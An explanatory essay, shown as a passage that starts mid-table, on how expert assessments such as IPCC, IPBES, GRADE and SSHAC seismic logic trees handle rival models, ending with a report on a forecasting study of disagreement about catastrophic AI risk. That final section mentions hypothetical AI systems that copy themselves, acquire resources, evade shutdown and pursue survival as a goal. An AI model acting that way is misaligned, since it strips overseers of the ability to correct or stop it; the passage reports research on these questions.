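|---|---|---|---|
| Much | High | Well established | Well established |
| Limited | High | Established but incomplete | Established but incomplete |
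| Much | Low | Unresolved | Competing explanations |
| Limited | Low | Inconclusive | Speculative |

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of ecosystems that preceded IPBES, still used the older terms in its 2005 reports. Its 2003 planning volume, *Ecosystems and Human Well-being*, explained that uncertainty can come from a lack of information or from disagreement about what is known.

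The definition of the box changed along with its name. Moss and Schneider meant it for cases where different models account for different parts of the evidence. In the IPBES glossary, "unresolved" means that several independent studies exist "but conclusions do not agree". If ten studies by flood engineers and ten by seepage engineers all put the dam's yearly chance of failure at 1 in 200, an IPBES panel could call the figure "well established" because the conclusions agree. A panel in 2000 could have called it a case of competing explanations, and the town would then have known to ask what the explanations were.

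IPBES also advises its authors to avoid the label "unresolved" where possible, by rewording findings in terms of what is known. Its guide reprints a finding from the pollination assessment that honey bees kept by people, and their escaped descendants, "have changed visitation patterns to the native plants", labelled "unresolved". That sentence is confusing because it states as fact something marked as disputed. An author who followed the advice might write that honey bees visit many native plants, which would be well established but would leave out the dispute. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had warned against a similar habit of making statements too vague to refute, such as that desalination "could alter biodiversity".

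The reasons for a low rating belong in the chapter, where authors must describe the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. IPBES lists four sources of low confidence: imprecise words, unpredictable systems, limits of methods and data, and "differences in understanding of the world". The fourth is close to a disagreement about framing, but the guide's example is organic farming, which looks better or worse depending on whether a person cares more about wildlife on farms or beyond them. Two people with these opposite preferences could still forecast the same effects on wildlife, so the category mixes differences over values with differences over models.

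### GRADE

Cochrane reviewers rate certainty with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization. They rate each outcome separately, so one review might have high certainty about pain and low certainty about deaths. According to the Cochrane handbook, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies generally starts at "low". Reviewers can then lower the rating to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for five reasons:

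- *Risk of bias*: flaws in how researchers ran the studies.
- *Inconsistency*: results that differ for no reason the reviewers can find.
- *Indirectness*: studies of different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- *Imprecision*: too few patients or events, which makes the confidence interval wide.
- *Publication bias*: signs that researchers have left unwelcome results unpublished.

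A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can also raise a rating, usually for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

A conflict between models usually shows up as inconsistency between trial results. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers to write down, before they see the results, ideally no more than three predictions about which patients or versions of a treatment will do better. If the trials conflict and a prediction credibly explains why, reviewers publish a separate estimate and rating for each group. If no prediction does, they publish one pooled estimate with a lower rating. Guyatt and colleagues think inconsistency so rarely justifies lowering the rating by two levels that reviewers can ignore the possibility.

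Reviewers using GRADE can therefore distinguish between two models if they thought of the right explanation in advance. Someone who rejects their account of an illness, as many ME/CFS patients did, has to persuade them to include the rival explanation as a prediction. If the eligible trials all come from supporters of one model, their results may agree, and reviewers will find no inconsistency. Reviewers never lower the rating for inconsistency when there is only one trial.

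The rating also depends on the question reviewers ask. Guyatt and colleagues describe 13 trials of an anaesthetic injected around the knee after surgery, which reduced pain by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. The trials differed greatly in how much the injection helped, but 12 of the 13 favoured it, so reviewers who ask whether it helps at all have no reason to lower the rating. Reviewers who ask whether it helps by at least 10 points, the smallest difference they think matters to patients, should lower the rating, because five trials found a smaller reduction and eight found one of 10 points or more.

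### One finding on all three scales

Guyatt and colleagues also invent four trials with conflicting results. Suppose the trials measure deaths among patients given a drug that prevents blood clots but sometimes causes bleeding. About 67 in every 1,000 untreated patients die. One group of researchers expects the drug to reduce deaths because they think clots cause most of them. Another expects it to increase deaths because they think bleeding is the main cause.

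| Trial | Risk ratio | Deaths per 1,000 treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 83 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 78 |
| All four pooled | 0.74 | 49 |

The pooled figure suggests that the drug saves 18 lives per 1,000 patients, which none of the trials found and neither group believes. Four other invented trials, with risk ratios between 0.71 and 0.76, pool to almost the same risk ratio, 0.73. The 95% confidence interval for the four conflicting trials is 0.64 to 0.86, which contains none of their results. That interval assumes that every trial measured the same true effect. Allowing the true effect to vary between trials widens it to roughly 0.4 to 1.3.

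A single trial with about 800 patients could easily have produced the same risk ratio of 0.74 and the same interval of 0.4 to 1.3. The table shows the labels authors might reasonably choose in each case.

| Scale | Four conflicting trials | One small trial |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Low confidence (medium evidence, low agreement) | Low confidence (limited evidence, medium agreement) |
| IPBES | Unresolved | Established but incomplete, or inconclusive |
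| GRADE | Moderate or low certainty | Moderate or low certainty |

GRADE reviewers would lower the rating for the four trials because of inconsistency, and perhaps again for imprecision if they used the wider interval. They would lower the rating for the single trial once or twice for imprecision alone. Only IPBES has labels that distinguish the two cases. IPCC authors could distinguish them by printing the terms for evidence and agreement, and arguably should do so here because the effect might go either way.

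After one small trial, the sensible next step is a larger one. If four trials conflict, a larger trial on the same mixture of patients would produce another average, so a health minister should instead pay for research into which patients bleed. GRADE requires reviewers to explain every lowered rating, usually in a footnote to a table, so the minister's adviser could find the reason.

### How the 2007 sea-level range left out ice flow

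The IPCC has had to publish sea-level projections even though experts couldn't agree on a model. Ice sheets lose ice partly by melting and partly by flowing into the sea. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow several times faster. The computer models of the time couldn't reproduce changes like this.

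IPCC authors already had a guidance note (IPCC, 2005) that listed "structural uncertainty" as a separate type and included competing conceptual frameworks in it. But when they wrote the 2007 report, they had no ice model they trusted, and they judged that they understood rapid ice flow too poorly to give its likelihood, a best estimate or an upper limit for sea-level rise. They therefore covered faster ice flow only in a warning beside the range. For very high emissions, the printed range was 26 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100 across all its scenarios, so a reader who compared the upper figures could conclude that the danger had receded.

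Criticism came quickly. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf used the past relationship between temperature and the rate of sea-level rise, instead of ice models, to project a rise of 50 to 140 centimetres by 2100. The climate scientist James Hansen blamed scientists' reluctance to state alarming conclusions. Replying to Michael Oppenheimer's article in *Science*, Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and other authors said that what the range left out was stated openly in the report.

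Solomon's reply was accurate, but the omission still seems to have been a mistake, since planners could overlook the warning. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and, in 2012, attributed the missing projection partly to new observations and partly to how the IPCC had chosen and grouped its authors, so a different set of authors might have printed a number.

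### The two sets of projections in 2021

By 2021 the dispute was more specifically about whether ice cliffs would collapse. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard proposed that once warming removes the floating shelves, ice cliffs standing about 100 metres above the water will collapse under their own weight and expose taller cliffs behind them. Their model projected that Antarctica alone would add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues replied in 2019 that researchers could reproduce past sea levels and recent ice loss without any cliff collapse, and that without it Antarctica was very unlikely to add more than 43 centimetres. Both models fitted the same records, so the records couldn't settle which was right.

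The IPCC's 2021 report used the term "deep uncertainty" for these ice processes. It defined the term to cover cases in which experts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities, which is close to structural disagreement. The report gave two sets of projections. The first used processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. The second, labelled "low confidence", added a later version of the ice-cliff model and a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for their estimates. The figures below are for very high emissions and give the rise by 2100 from the 1995–2014 average.

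| Projection | Middle estimate | Range from 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Medium confidence | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Low confidence | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

The 95th percentile of the low-confidence set is 2.3 metres. In the summary for policymakers, the authors said they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Each range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile given by any of the methods used, so the upper end comes from the most pessimistic method. Unlike formal pooling, this does not require anyone to decide how much weight each model deserves, so it avoids the averages that misled readers about the dam and the four trials.

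But the low-confidence range doesn't show which experts hold which view. A reader of "0.63–1.60 m" can't tell how much of the upper part depends on collapsing cliffs and how much on the specialists' judgement, which may include quite different worries. The label also doesn't indicate whether the chance of cliff collapse is 2% or 30%, and a planner would treat those differently.

### Do users ignore the low-confidence figures?

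Separate figures help most when a decision is expensive to reverse. A town that can add to its sea wall in 2060 could build for 1 metre of sea-level rise now and monitor the ice. The designers of a coastal nuclear power station can't move it later, so they would want to know about 1.6 metres, or 2.3.

The US government's 2022 technical report on sea level used the IPCC's low-confidence projections in building its higher scenarios, which reach 1.5 and 2 metres by 2100. American planners who follow that report therefore see figures outside the IPCC's main range.

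Separating the low-confidence projections also makes them easy to leave out. The IPCC's summary gives the main ranges for five emissions scenarios and shows the low-confidence projection as a dashed line in a chart and a sentence in the text. Robert Kopp and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 chapter, reviewed earlier sea-level reports in *Nature Climate Change* in 2023. They described how regional assessments and planning guidance simplify the IPCC's figures, and explained that the 2021 authors had designed their presentation so that simplified versions would keep both kinds of uncertainty. This was a reasonable concern, since an engineer who needs one number for a sea wall will naturally prefer the one with the higher confidence rating.

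A planner can also easily misread "low confidence" as meaning that a large rise is improbable, when the authors meant that they couldn't say how probable it is. A campaigner can make the opposite mistake by quoting 2 metres as the IPCC's forecast.

Even so, the 2021 approach was a clear improvement on 2007, when readers got a warning about the disputed processes but no number. It also gave researchers a question they could test. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice models to study Thwaites Glacier, one of the most worrying in West Antarctica, and found that runaway cliff collapse was unlikely there this century. One study of one glacier doesn't settle the dispute, but the next authors can reconsider the ice-cliff projections without redoing the main range.

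### How often the labels appear

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the standard phrases in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence was medium, and the average likelihood was "likely" or, for outcomes that authors did not expect, "unlikely". The researchers considered this language remarkably cautious and attributed it partly to the IPCC's own recommendations.

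Nobody appears to have published a similar count of "unresolved" in IPBES reports or "low agreement" in IPCC reports. Such a count would be useful but would probably understate how much experts disagree, because advice at both bodies discourages authors from printing the labels that mark a dispute. Comparing the drafts of a summary with the final version could give a better measure by showing which disputed findings disappeared or became vaguer.

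The IPCC is preparing its seventh assessment and does not seem to have replaced the 2010 guidance on uncertainty. An IPCC (2026) background paper for workshops on assessment methods covers artificial intelligence, systematic reviews and other ways of combining evidence, and the evaluation of policies after governments have adopted them. Policy evaluation will test the confidence scale, because economists who use different methods to evaluate the same carbon tax can disagree about what would have happened without it. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a recent preprint, is about how to apply the scale to such studies.

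## Giving rival models weights and combining them

"Low confidence" can't be used in a calculation. An engineer designing a nuclear reactor needs to know how often the ground will shake harder than the building can withstand, even if seismologists disagree about how to work that out. Under NRC rules, companies must address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates with an appropriate analysis, such as a probabilistic one. They usually do this with a logic tree, assigning each rival model a weight and combining the results. Two studies that covered the same reactors but reached different answers strongly influenced the current rules for building these trees.

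### Two studies of the same reactors

In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, made its own estimates for most of the same sites. Large earthquakes are so rare there that scientists do not fully understand their causes, and both groups relied heavily on experts.

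The two studies gave significantly different mean hazards at most sites. Their medians, the values with half of the combined estimates above and half below, were much closer. The difference in means affected nuclear policy, and several attempts over the next few years failed to explain it fully.

The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI then appointed seven specialists to the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concludes that such studies differ mainly because analysts collect and combine judgements differently, not because of the earth science. Livermore had questioned its experts individually and then combined their answers. EPRI had put its geoscientists into teams, and its own analysts had weighted the ground-motion equations.

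The committee described how an average can go wrong, though it did not look for particular mistakes in the two studies. In some earlier studies that gave every expert equal weight, one indefensibly high estimate had swamped all the others, and not even the expert who gave it would have called the resulting mean typical of the field. A median hardly moves when one estimate is extreme, which fits the pattern in the two studies. Livermore later questioned its experts again, and its new means were much closer to EPRI's.

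### From earthquakes to a logic tree

Seismologists use the same basic formula in nearly all these studies. It gives the yearly rate *λ* of shaking stronger than some level *a*:

*λ*(*a*) = *ν*₁*P*₁(*a*) + *ν*₂*P*₂(*a*) + …

Each term covers one source of earthquakes, such as a fault. *ν* is the number of earthquakes the source produces in a year, and *P*(*a*) is the share of them that shake the site harder than *a*. Suppose the only source near a plant produces an earthquake every 50 years, and 1 in 200 of those would shake the plant hard enough to cause a serious accident. The yearly risk is then 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000.

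Experts can disagree about every part of this calculation. A logic tree has a fork for each disagreement, as in this invented example:

| Fork | One option (weight) | Other option (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earthquake sources are | Map 1 (0.7) | Map 2 (0.3) |
| Largest possible earthquake | Magnitude 6.5 (0.6) | Magnitude 7.5 (0.4) |
| How fast shaking fades with distance | Equation 1 (0.5) | Equation 2 (0.5) |

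This tree has eight paths, and the weight of each path is the product of the weights along it. The path through Map 1, magnitude 6.5 and Equation 1 has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Analysts run the formula along every path and get eight estimates whose weights add up to 1. Real trees can be much larger, and one with ten forks of three options each would have 59,049 paths.

The branches represent only what experts don't know, which Budnitz and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. They separate it from aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation from one earthquake to the next, which goes into the formula itself. Thousands of years of records from a site would almost eliminate the epistemic uncertainty, but nobody could still predict how strong next year's worst shaking would be. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of the National Academies' review of the SSHAC report,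 much or most of the work in such a study goes into handling uncertainty.

### The SSHAC procedure

The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), describes four levels of study. At Level 1 a small team works mainly from existing research. At Level 4 a panel of experts evaluate the models separately, and a facilitator combines their judgements. At Level 3, which US nuclear plants have used most in recent years, one team evaluates the models and builds the tree:

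1. At a first workshop, the team and outside specialists identify the most important questions and the data that bear on them.
2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models present and defend them.
3. The team builds the branches and assigns the weights, with written reasons.
4. At a third workshop, the team shows how each branch affects the preliminary results, and then revises the tree.
5. A review panel that has followed the whole project sends the sponsor a closure letter, which completes the review.

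The procedure separates "proponents", who each argue for one model, from "evaluators", who have to judge all of them. In a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, the organisers could remove an evaluator who backed only one model. So everyone who assigns weights has already accepted that more than one model deserves weight. Radford and Rossi, who each dissented in favour of one radiation curve, could have spoken at such a workshop but probably could not have helped to set the weights.

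Budnitz and colleagues wanted the weights to represent the whole informed technical community, not just the panel. At Level 4, the experts therefore give their own judgements and then estimate what the wider community would say. The committee described an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could strike throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that opinion a fifth of the weight. If the expert admits to being the only one in a hundred who holds it, the committee would give it a hundredth.

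The 2018 guidance sets a slightly different goal, to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the spread around it and its outer limits. A well-argued model with few supporters does better under this standard than under a head count, although the team still has to decide what is defensible. NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the right range. Confidence therefore depends on the procedure and the review panel's endorsement, and a panel will struggle to notice a model that nobody in the field has thought of.

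The sponsors also told the committee in advance not to compare probabilistic studies with "deterministic" ones, in which engineers typically choose a severe earthquake and design the plant to survive it. An engineer who thinks the deterministic approach is right can't add it to the tree as a branch.

A National Academies panel that reviewed the report thought its most important message was that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully improve a study. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the commission asked every operating US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the companies used Level 3 studies. Analysts have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

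### What a finished study contains

A SSHAC study gives the mean hazard, the median and percentile curves. If the logic tree includes the right options, the study team is 85% confident that the true hazard lies below the 85th-percentile curve. The study also shows how much each fork contributes to the spread, so a sponsor can see which disagreement is most worth paying to resolve. The documentation must justify the models in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation.

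A reader of the full study can therefore change a weight and see how the result changes, which a confidence rating does not allow. Budnitz and colleagues warn that reporting only the mean is incomplete when experts are very uncertain, because unlikely but very high values can dominate the mean.

Two models are enough to show this. Model A is the calculation above, with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000. Model B uses an equation in which shaking fades much more slowly, so that half of all earthquakes would cause an accident and the risk is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the mean is:

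0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.00006 + 0.004 = 0.00406

Model B has the smaller weight but supplies over 98% of the mean. If the analysts cut its weight to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.00109, about a quarter of what it was. The median stays at 1 in 10,000, because A has more than half the weight in both cases. Two teams that weight the same two models differently could therefore report identical medians and very different means.

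The weights can also change the decision. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and the owner could remove the risk by strengthening the plant for $2 million a year. With a weight of 0.4 on B, the expected loss is $4.1 million a year, so strengthening is worth the money. With a weight of 0.1, the expected loss is $1.1 million a year, which is less than strengthening would cost. The two are equal when the weight on B is about 0.19.

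### Two pooling formulas

The mean above is a linear average, in which analysts multiply each model's probability by its weight and add the results. They can pool the probabilities of several experts in the same way. If exactly one model is right, and each weight is the chance that its model is right, probability theory requires this formula.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Analysts raise each expert's or model's odds to the power of its weight *w*, multiply the results and convert back to a probability:

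*o* = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)]^*w*₁ × [*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]^*w*₂, and *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*)

| Weight on Model B | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0041 (1 in 246) | 0.00063 (1 in about 1,600) |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 (1 in 917) | 0.00016 (1 in about 6,300) |

The geometric mean depends on how many times larger one estimate is than another, so the higher model does not dominate it. If all the experts learn the same new fact and update correctly, analysts also get the same geometric mean whether they pool before or after the update, which is not true of the linear average. But an expert who gives a probability of zero forces the result to zero, whatever the others think.

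With a weight of 0.4 on B, spending the $2 million is justified under the linear average but not under the geometric mean. Analysts who pool rival models therefore have to defend their choice of formula as well as their weights.

### What a weight on a model means

Weights that add up to 1 can be the probabilities that each model is true only if exactly one model on the list is true. Budnitz and colleagues think no single interpretation of a complex question in earth science is the correct one. Every equation for ground motion is an approximation. If none of the listed models is true, each has zero probability of being true, so the weights must mean something else.

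The weights could measure how accurately each model forecasts compared with the others. Analysts can check this for moderate earthquakes, which are fairly common, but they have few or no records of the extreme shaking that matters most for a reactor. The weights could instead measure each model's support among informed experts, as the 1997 committee intended. The mean is then the average opinion of a profession, which may help a regulator justify a decision but isn't necessarily the chance of an accident. Or the weights could show how far a particular team would rely on each model for the decision at hand, in which case another team could reasonably choose different weights.

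Experts sometimes assign weights without agreeing on what the weights mean. In a 1980s study of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, experts divided weights among five pressures at which the building around the reactor might burst. Budnitz and colleagues report that the reviewers each had a somewhat different idea of what they were supposed to provide.

Weights also depend on which models analysts list. If three of four equations are near copies of each other and each gets a quarter of the weight, one idea gets three-quarters. Some American analysts avoid this by grouping similar equations into clusters, then weighting both the clusters and the equations inside them. They set these weights partly by comparing the equations with recorded earthquakes.

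### The case against combining

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which they asked 16 leading climate scientists each for a probability distribution for the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. One scientist expected about 0.3°C and was nearly certain, while most of the others expected about 2 to 4°C. The gap is probably too wide to come from different readings of the same model.

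Giving every model equal weight would let the sceptic's view lower the average forecast only slightly. But large cuts in emissions would have been a waste if the sceptic was right, and delay would have been dangerous if the others were right.

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, argues that combining judgements is rarely appropriate when experts disagree about which model is right. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct, so counting experts does not produce sound weights. Keith recommends working out the consequences of each expert's judgement separately. If they all lead to the same decision, there is no need to combine them. If they lead to different decisions, combining them hides the disagreement that the decision maker needs to know about.

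Morgan took a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), arguing that averaging can be sensible when experts disagree about a parameter, but that analysts should usually keep the judgements separate when the disagreement is structural. Morgan added that nobody knows enough about some topics to make an informed forecast. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warned against treating experts' judgements as a cheap substitute for research.

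The 16 interviews are good evidence that specialists can confidently hold incompatible views. They are weaker evidence that pooling does harm, because 15 of the 16 specialists largely agreed, and a policy based on the average would probably have suited those 15. Pooling is more dangerous when specialists are more evenly split or when the models lead to opposite recommendations, as they did for the dam.

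### Bounds, and testing each policy under every model

Analysts can publish bounds on the probability instead of one combined distribution. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues question the usual assumption that a single set of probabilities can capture what climate experts know. In 2009 Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists for ranges of probability for five major changes, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Kriegler's team calculated a lower bound of 0.16 on the probability of triggering at least one of these changes if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C, and 0.56 if it warmed by more than 4°C.

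Those lower bounds are useful because they are high enough to worry a government. Bounds are less useful to the reactor's owner, who would learn only that the yearly risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, when strengthening the plant is worth the money only at the high end of that range. The IPCC's low-confidence range for sea level leaves planners with a similar problem.

Analysts can also test each policy under every model. Suppose the owner has a third option, a partial repair that costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the risk by 80%. The table gives each option's yearly cost in millions of dollars, including expected accident losses.

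| Option | If Model A is right | If Model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Partial repair | 0.52 | 2.50 |
| Full strengthening | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The partial repair is never more than $0.5 million worse than the cheapest option under either model, though it is the cheapest under neither. Doing nothing could be $8 million worse, and full strengthening $1.9 million worse. The partial repair also has the lowest average cost for any weight on B between about 0.05 and 0.75, so two teams that put the weight at 0.1 and 0.4 would give the same advice.

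Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes published an early study of this kind in 1996, in the same journal issue as Keith's article. They simulated climate policies under many different assumptions about costs and damage. Doing little and making large emissions cuts each did badly under some assumptions, but a policy that changed as evidence arrived avoided the worst mistakes.

### Why many analysts still use weights

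Testing policies under every model still requires judgement about which models to include. Suppose a third seismologist proposes Model C, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10. Under C, the partial repair costs $20.5 million a year, including expected losses, and full strengthening still costs $2 million. An owner who wants to avoid the worst mistake should now choose full strengthening, even if almost every other seismologist thinks C is absurd. Leaving C out would avoid this result, but it amounts to giving C a weight of zero.

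Decisions also imply weights. An owner who knows about both A and B, wants the lowest average cost and does nothing is acting as if B's weight were below about 0.05. Budnitz and colleagues prefer explicit weights where feasible, because reviewers can compare them and experts who have to state them are less likely to take extreme positions they can't defend. But if experts find fixed numbers artificial, the committee allows the person combining the judgements to weigh the arguments more loosely and explain the result.

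Some defenders of weighting have tested it. Cooke (2007) wants analysts to treat expert judgements as scientific data. In Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer the questions that matter for the decision, along with some questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. Experts get more weight if their probability ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Experts whose ranges miss the true answers too often can get no weight.

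Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite a 2017 review by Abigail Colson and Cooke of 33 professional studies that used the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke calculated performance-based weights from some of the test questions and used the rest to compare them with equal weights. The performance-based weights did better overall in 26 of the 33 studies, mainly because they gave narrower ranges. Scientists advising on the volcanic eruption in Montserrat used the Classical Model, as did Bamber's study of ice-sheet specialists.

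These results support weighting experts, but they give less support for weighting models. An expert can be good at estimating known quantities and still have the wrong model of an event that nobody has observed. Rival radiation curves, for example, can predict the same answers at high doses, so experts' scores on test questions about high doses can't show which curve to trust at low doses.

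## What experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Analysts have little basis for weighting these forecasts because there are no past human extinctions on which to score the experts.

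The evidence suggests that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree mostly about how to frame the problem. Even when they assume the same facts about the next few years, they give very different estimates of the risk, because they have different accounts of what a highly capable AI would do and trust different kinds of argument. Part of the dispute is about timing, and part of it narrows when researchers ask a broader question.

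### Eight weeks of argument

The most detailed evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of this group.

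The participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants.

The arguments had little to do with even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

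Participants in adversarial collaborations often change their beliefs little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the AI study, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

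The researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can help explain the two ends of the debate but can't show how many experts are at each end. In the larger tournament before it, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%.

### Giving both sides the same facts

The project came close to testing whether agreeing on the facts would end the dispute. It asked participants to suppose that a particular event had happened by 2030 and then to forecast again. The researchers chose a few dozen of these possible cruxes from about 250 ideas. The table shows the median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 for some of them. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

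| Suppose that by 2030… | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 0.10% | 6% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two major powers have been at war for at least a year | 0.20% | 40% |
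| Companies' investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 0.05% | 10% |

In every row the concerned estimate is at least 20 times the sceptical one.

The finding about copying and shutdown was the best crux. It could come from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or from any similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect for every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic, alias Blake, started with an estimate of 0.2% and the concerned participant, alias Yael, with 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

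- If evaluators make the finding, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap grows to about 30.3 points.
- If they don't, Yael goes down to 19.4% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap shrinks to about 19.2 points.

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22%. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, roughly one point less than before. On the study's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if 2030 arrives without the finding.

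These small effects don't prove that the two sides have different models. The year 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100, and the researchers asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how participants would react to several together. A low estimate also limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large increase. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

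The reasons participants gave are better evidence of a framing disagreement. Nearly all the sceptics would worry more if evaluators made the finding. Some concerned participants would too, because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Other concerned participants would worry less, because it would show that the tests had caught the problem in time. These two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same event, as the two dam engineers do when considering a higher wall.

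The groups also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but this would not have changed the median sceptic's view. The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

### Four disagreements about how a catastrophe would happen

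Both groups think AI will probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements between the groups about what happens next.

| Point in dispute | Sceptics tend to think | Concerned participants tend to think |
|---|---|---|
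| How long until AI far exceeds people in every relevant way | Centuries, partly because physical abilities and a long tail of odd tasks will hold it back | Decades |
| Whether AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | There is too little evidence to expect it | It is likely, because resources and survival help with almost any goal |
| Whether killing everyone will stay difficult | Yes, since people live in so many places | Not for an AI much more capable than people |
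| How well society will respond | Early warnings will lead to testing and restrictions | Competition will push companies and governments to hurry |

Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The dates differ because the two groups have different ideas of how the world changes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Better measurements of today's AI can't show which of these starting points is right.

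The sides also disagree about whether extinction or survival depends on many conditions. Sceptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong, while a concerned participant with the alias Yael said that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival needs many things to go right. Suppose five independent things matter, and everyone agrees that each has a 50% chance of going well. The chance of extinction is then about 3% if extinction requires all five to go wrong, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go right.

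- If a catastrophe requires all five to go badly, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.
- If survival requires all five to go well, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

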